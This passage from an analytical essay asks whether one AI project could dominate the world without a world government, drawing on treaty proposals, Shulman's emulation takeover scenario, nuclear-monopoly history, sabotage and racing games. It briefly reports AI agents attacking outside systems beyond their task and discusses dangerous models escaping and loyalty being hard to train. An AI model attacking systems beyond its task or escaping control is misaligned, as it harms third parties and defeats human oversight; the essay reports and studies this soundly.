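This is why the draft treaty restricts research, which is much harder to inspect than a building. Scher and colleagues think the restrictions are feasible because few people do this research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, and that the number of people critical to the frontier is probably in the hundreds. Inspectors could interview these people and track where they work. Barnett points out that this stops working once AI can do the research. METR estimates that AI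 has already helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast, which suggests that this shift is happening.

Barnett's paper describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse: continued gains in efficiency, new methods that need much less computation, and the development, public release or escape of a dangerous model. Inspectors would find it hard to police a model that already exists, because training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few. Its developer also makes many copies during development and cannot prove that it has deleted them all. While the Atomic Development Authority could have counted uranium, an AI authority set up after a dangerous model existed would have to watch almost every powerful chip in the world.

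A government preparing to cheat would probably stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Top researchers might move to countries outside the treaty. A limit that stayed the same for two years would also be a sign of failure, unless efficiency had stopped improving.

### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, considers how a dominant project could come before a world government. It argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, could become a world government without anyone having planned it.

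The argument is that whoever runs the project decides whom the AI should obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AI then improves itself very quickly, the board controls something far more capable than anything its rivals have. The board might use it to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a similar AI. The board would then have most of the powers in the first table and could decide whether to give any of them up.

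If this is right, dominance would produce Hanson's condition rather than require it. That again depends mainly on how quickly a project can use its lead to extend it. Forethought thinks such rapid improvement is fairly likely, but acknowledges that bottlenecks could slow it and let competitors catch up. The speed-up at Anthropic is still far smaller than the argument requires.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its government has far more force and would step in. A national project faces only foreign governments, which could threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain unless they got access. An international project would be the hardest to stop, since it could include the whole supply chain and would leave fewer opponents outside. A body like MAGIC would therefore be the best way to hold rivals back, but also the most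 likely to become too strong for its members to control.

Forethought suggests a coalition of democracies with a temporary constitution that members must renegotiate after some years, as the founders of Intelsat did. Votes would be weighted and each member's share fixed, because otherwise a country could gain power by adding citizens, which might be quick if digital minds could vote. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and believable promises to respect their sovereignty, because a state that feared conquest might steal the model or bomb the project. But once the project had outgrown everyone else, it is hard to see who could make it keep those promises or give up power on schedule.

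### Arguments for and against world government

Assadi gives a reason largely unrelated to dominance for wanting a world government. Competition can push the world into a state that almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farming societies grew and took the land. Something similar could happen with digital minds that copy and modify themselves to work harder.

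If none of Assadi's three conditions for stopping this holds, competition decides. The chance of such a future is therefore at least

*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given that) × *P*(no strong defence, given both).

Someone who put these at 80%, 70% and 80% would have to accept a chance of at least 45%, if humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. Assadi argues only that anyone who dismisses the danger has to be very confident about at least one of the conditions, and doesn't argue for particular numbers.

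A world government could form voluntarily or by conquest. The IAEA relies on inducements such as access to civilian technology, and Assadi notes that a global body able to enforce its decisions directly would already be a world government. As for conquest, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar jump could take a country from 15% to about 95%, unless other countries made the jump at about the same time. Human societies have grown from bands to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world.

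The main objection is the risk of tyranny. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks a global totalitarian state could last much longer than any earlier one. It would have no free neighbours to remind people that life could be better. It could also stagnate without a rival overtaking it, and stagnation would help it survive, because a regime that bans all change doesn't have to work out which changes threaten it.

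Hanson also worries about "rot". Companies, legal systems and large programs tend to become rigid and work less well with age, and competitors eventually replace them. A world government would have no competitors, so its faults could keep accumulating. If it also ran the only advanced AI project, that project might slow down as the sewing-machine patent pool did.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative may be worse. If a private company builds an obedient superintelligence first, they argue, between one and ten people could control it. Their treaty would at least allow time to build better institutions. This is a fair defence of a temporary ban, but it doesn't apply to an authority that builds the superintelligence itself.

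The usual protections against tyranny are a right to leave, a veto for those who might be harmed, and limits on searches. Each would deny a world government a power it needs to hold rivals back. States that insist on these protections, as the great powers always have, will get something closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to the Baruch Plan.

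## What a single state could do alone

The great powers' vetoes and rights of exit from an agreement do not protect them from a state that acts without one. A leading state already has courts, police and an army. It could merge its own developers by law and sabotage or bomb foreign projects without help from other states. If that worked, one project would dominate without a cartel and apparently without a world government, so this is the main counterexample to Hanson's claim.

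### Shulman's scenario

Carl Shulman described such a state in comments on the emulation post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. The scenario has four steps:

1. A state that controls much of the world's computing hardware develops brain emulation in its own Manhattan Project. It scans only a few people, chosen for their intelligence, expertise and loyalty.
2. It hands its server farms over to copies of them. Some copies run military robots and watch the population, so nobody can rebel. Foreign powers could still attack, but that would mean nuclear war, as it would today.
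3. Other copies work on improving emulation at thousands or even millions of times human speed.
4. After billions of person-years of work, they build new infrastructure within days and extend the state's control to the rest of the planet.

A follow-up post explains why hardware matters so much. Let *s* be the project's knowledge, measured in researcher-years, *h* its hardware, and *e*(*s*) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

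*ds/dt* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

In this equation, *h* only changes the speed of progress, whereas Shulman thought that enough extra hardware could turn steady growth into an explosion. A state with seven times its rival's hardware would make the same discoveries in the same order, seven times as fast. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has about seven times China's AI computing power. If both countries started level, used all their chips for research and learned nothing from each other, a year of Chinese progress would take the Americans about seven weeks. But real research also needs experiments and factories, which extra hardware can't speed up as much, and China does learn from American models.

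Loyalty may be a bigger problem for AI than for emulation. Shulman's state could start by emulating loyal people, but an AI developer has to train its models to be loyal. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems even though their task didn't call for it.

### Hanson's warning about total war

Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", then gave a fuller answer in a post called "Total Tech Wars". Any new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a war. Hanson worried that this description would make itself true, because "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". If a state expects its rivals to use emulation for conquest, it has to prepare to do the same, and its preparations confirm the rivals' fears. Hanson also thought that governments overestimate the advantage of being first and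 have wasted a lot of money on races they believed they had to win. Anyone who thinks emulation is different needs a reason other than the expectation of war.

Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technology by how they progress. If progress is smooth, nobody can take over, even if everyone keeps secrets. If it is steep, one participant will pull ahead unless they all share what they know. If it has cliffs, a single discovery can let somebody take over despite earlier sharing. Beliefs about war decide the outcome only when progress is steep. Yudkowsky expected AI to have cliffs, but the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic looks more like steep progress, in which case Hanson's warning applies.

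Shulman denied saying that peace was impossible. He expected that a state able to disarm all others safely would do it, so he wanted treaties with inspections in place before any state had that ability, rather than trust in the leader's motives. Even if he is right about the danger, such treaties are hard to get, because a follower has the most reason to distrust inspectors when the leader is close to winning.

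### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. It had a reason to stop the Soviet Union from getting them, but its means of doing so were more limited than they appeared, because its stockpile, whose size it kept secret at the time, was small.

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
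| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Even these numbers overstate the force's strength. The army stored the early bombs in parts, and a team of about 40 needed two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States did not have enough bombs for this plan until about the year its monopoly ended.

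Several well-known people still favoured using the monopoly while it lasted. Leslie Groves wrote in January 1946 that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately urged a showdown before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. Russell's public proposals were closer to an ultimatum. He wanted the West to invite the Soviet Union to join an international authority and threaten war if it refused. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, wanted a first strike. James Miller, an economist who took part in the 2008 debate, told Hanson to ask what von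 Neumann would do about emulation.

President Truman never adopted any of this. The United States had shrunk its forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million by 1947, so it couldn't have occupied the Soviet Union or defended Europe. It didn't know where many of the Soviet nuclear sites were, and its officials thought they had several more years before the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Many Americans found an unprovoked attack repugnant, and an official strategy paper of April 1950 rejected it for that reason and because it probably wouldn't work.

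The nuclear monopoly didn't even give the United States its way in smaller disputes. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29s to Britain, the same type of bomber that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. The blockade lasted most of another year, until an airlift had made it pointless.

This is good evidence that a state can have the only weapon of its kind and still not control its rivals. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the copies in Shulman's scenario could search a city, govern it and build more bombs, whereas an atomic bomb can only destroy the city. The Americans also expected their lead to last longer than it did, and a leading state with better information about its rival might be more tempted to use its advantage.

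### How much time sabotage and air strikes have bought

A state could also try to stop a foreign project by means short of war. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. American officials raised the idea with the Soviet Union in 1963 but did not win its agreement. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested a bomb the next month.

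States have attacked weaker countries' programmes more often, and people still dispute what the attacks achieved.

| Target | Attack | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli air strike | Several years, or less than none if it spurred Iraq on |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2009–10 | The Stuxnet computer worm | From almost nothing to two years |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israeli air strike | Syria never rebuilt it |
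| Three nuclear sites in Iran, June 2025 | American air strikes, after a week of Israeli ones | A few months in an early American intelligence estimate, up to two years in a later Pentagon one |

Supporters of Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor argue that without it Iraq might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's weapons effort had been drifting and that the attack made Saddam Hussein commit to it. Iraq then spent the 1980s on the secret enrichment programme that inspectors missed until 1991. Nobody can know when Iraq would have built a bomb without the strike, but the strike didn't end its attempts.

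Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials told reporters that the sabotage had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts think the delay was much shorter, since Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising.

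A delay of 18 months is short for a nuclear programme but long for AI. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would double five times in that period, creating a 32-fold gap. A state could also repeat the attacks. If each one delays the rival by *D* months and takes the attacker *P* months to prepare, the lead grows by *D*/*P* months every month. Yearly attacks that each delayed the rival by six months would turn a six-month lead into an 18-month one within two years. But each later attack would probably gain less, because the rival could spread its chips over more sites, bury them or improve its security.

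A single state has been able to delay weak rivals, but no state has openly tried this against a rival that could destroy its cities. None of the countries in the table had nuclear weapons. The United States was unwilling to bomb China's nuclear programme even before China had the bomb, and attacking a Chinese programme now would be much riskier.

### Merging a country's developers

A state with several leading developers would also have to merge them into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the likely effects. Combining the developers' chips would speed the project up, and a bigger lead would let it slow down later for safety tests. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off chip supplies. A single project would also be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. If the government had justified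 the merger as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically harder.

A single project could be more or less secure than several. It has fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it is also a more attractive target, so foreign spies would try harder and start sooner.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing developers have a reason to sell their best models and the skill to notice if somebody has built a secret loyalty into a rival's model. With one project, both protections would depend on rules that the project might later ignore. For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that a merger would be harmful on balance, though it calls the question very uncertain.

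In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He ranks it against a private project and a national project on seven properties.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
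| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgments, but the national project's three last places indicate that the independence that lets a state act alone also makes other states more afraid of it. Belfield suggests that a surprise attack would be harder to plan in a joint project, because someone would have to persuade the allies and companies first.

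The allies also have leverage, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make equipment and parts that an American project needs. Belfield thinks these countries could threaten to start a project of their own with that equipment and those parts, but he doubts they would go through with it, since the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence. In his plan, the allies would be consulted but would probably have no vote, and they could leave if they were unhappy. So even the leading state can't quite do this alone, though it may need only its partners' cooperation, not their agreement on who should dominate.

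Neither a merger nor a partnership has to ban private developers. In Belfield's plan, the newest chips would go first, and perhaps only, to the joint project. After using them to train a model, the project could sell them to licensed companies and buy the next generation. He expects a new generation every one or two years, so outside companies' hardware would always be that far behind. Today's followers trail the leaders by only about six months.

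The American government might be able to do much the same by order. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took most of the computing power for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, which would amount to a ban without nationalising any company. Lawyers dispute whether the president could go that far without Congress or the courts.

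An attempt would be visible early, because the government would claim priority access to new chips and companies would cancel training runs or lend it their researchers. The attempt would be failing if those researchers left for private or foreign developers, or if the companies kept up with the government's project by using their older chips more efficiently.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think a national project would provoke attacks that would stop it. They imagine a compound in the American desert, easy to see from space, with a staff that would have to include many Chinese nationals. China would have reason to attack because the project might succeed and leave China at America's mercy, or might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone.

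Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state that tries to get a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with spying and could go on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally to missiles. Burying the data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position, and recommend making it safer by agreeing on what would trigger an attack, allowing inspections and building data centres far from cities.

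If this is right, a single state can't dominate, because any other capable state could stop it. But deterrence works only if the threat is credible, and *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt that it is. A well-funded project with AI to find and fix its security flaws might resist cyberattacks, which have rarely done severe damage even in wars between skilled opponents. A government would then have to use missiles, and it might fire them at the wrong building or misjudge how close its rival was to succeeding. Better algorithms also keep reducing the hardware a project needs, so sabotage might only delay the project.

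*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails at a more basic level. Let *V* be the value of winning by a nuclear first strike, *π* the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* the damage if it does retaliate, and *I* the cost of the attack. A first strike is worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

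If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, an attacker with a 90% chance of success needs a prize worth about 12. With a 10% chance, it needs one worth 910, so missiles that survive an attack keep the peace by lowering the attacker's chance of success. In a race for AI, retaliation may not be possible, because a state that has lost completely can't punish the winner. A state that wants to stop a rival has to act before the race is over, when it knows least about who is winning.

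This argument assumes that the leader's AI can disarm everyone else at once. A rival's nuclear missiles would still work on the day the leader finished training its model. The rival could retaliate against an attack until the leader found a way to destroy or block those missiles.

### The case for racing, and against it

People who want their country to race don't have to believe that racing is safe. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it should build, even though it would be risking human extinction. Supporters add that safety researchers need powerful models to study, that a leader can spend part of its lead on caution, and that a democracy would probably use the advantage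 better than an authoritarian state.

The example leaves out how the rival might react. If racing also carries a chance *w* of a disastrous war, the United States avoids every disaster with probability 0.9(1 − *w*), compared with 0.8 if it holds back. Racing is worse once *w* is above about 11%. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the danger of war is high for the same reason that racing looks attractive. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, rivals that understand this have a strong reason to attack first. They might hold off if they can steal the research, but then the leader loses its lead. In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and a Chinese or Russian planner could easily read that as a threat.

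Two papers that oppose racing use payoff tables to analyze the choice between racing and holding back. *Against racing to AGI* gives payoffs for its opponents' view as well as its own, and *The Manhattan Trap* gives a third set. The next table compares the three sets and adds how likely the rival must be to hold back before a state should do so too. In the last column, the rival is certain to race if the state does.

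| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Needed if the rival ignores what we do | Needed if racing makes it race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing (its critics' version) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never enough | 67% |
| *Against racing to AGI* | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 10% |

With the illustrative payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*, a state with any doubt about its rival still does better by racing, unless its own restraint makes the rival more likely to hold back. The disagreement is over whether restraint has that effect. The paper argues that it does, and that nobody was really racing in 2025, when governments were investing little in frontier models and researchers still moved between countries. China's later behaviour supports this to some extent. It left 600,000 advanced chips waiting in Hong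 Kong, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought the next two years would decide everything.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States, as the leader, might avoid a preventive war without stopping development, just by making its adversaries more confident that it wouldn't trample them even if it gained a decisive advantage. It would have to accept limits that other states could check. A project could still dominate the market under such limits, but the state behind it would have given up some of its power to hold rivals back.

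### Whether such a state would be a world government

If one state managed to stop every other state's project, it would be enforcing a rule that no state could refuse or leave, which is what a strong world government does. It might not collect taxes or settle borders, so it would fall short of Bostrom's singleton, but it would govern the world on this one subject. A defender of Hanson could therefore say that his condition had been met. A critic could answer that most people don't mean a conqueror when they talk about a world government, and that Hanson's claim had failed.

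If every winner counts as a world government, the claim can't be disproved, because whoever came to dominate would also be the authority that allowed it. The claim can be tested if that authority has to exist before anyone dominates. Hanson's reasoning suggests it should, since he was asking how a leader could get so far ahead while its rivals were free to compete.

| What happens | If a dominant state counts as a world government | If only a common institution counts |
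|---|---|---|
| A state uses its existing power to stop foreign projects, and its own project then dominates | The claim holds | The claim fails |
| A project gets far ahead of free rivals, and its state then uses the technology to stop them | The claim fails | The claim fails |

Shulman's scenario belongs mostly in the second row. The state starts with a lot of hardware, but its power to control other countries comes from the emulations themselves. If that happened, the claim would be false under any definition.

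The definition matters in the first row, and the broader one is more useful to a forecaster because a state could use export controls, sabotage and threats to do the same work as a treaty or international body. A forecaster who looked only for treaties and international bodies would miss such a state, find no treaty or body strong enough, and might conclude that no project can dominate. The United States has some of that power today, but it can't stop China's developers, and trying to stop them by force would risk nuclear war.

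A mixture of the two rows is more likely than either alone. A state might use chip controls and sabotage to stretch a six-month lead to two years, then use what its AI achieved in that time to stop everyone else. Whether this supported Hanson would depend on whether the original six months would have been enough.
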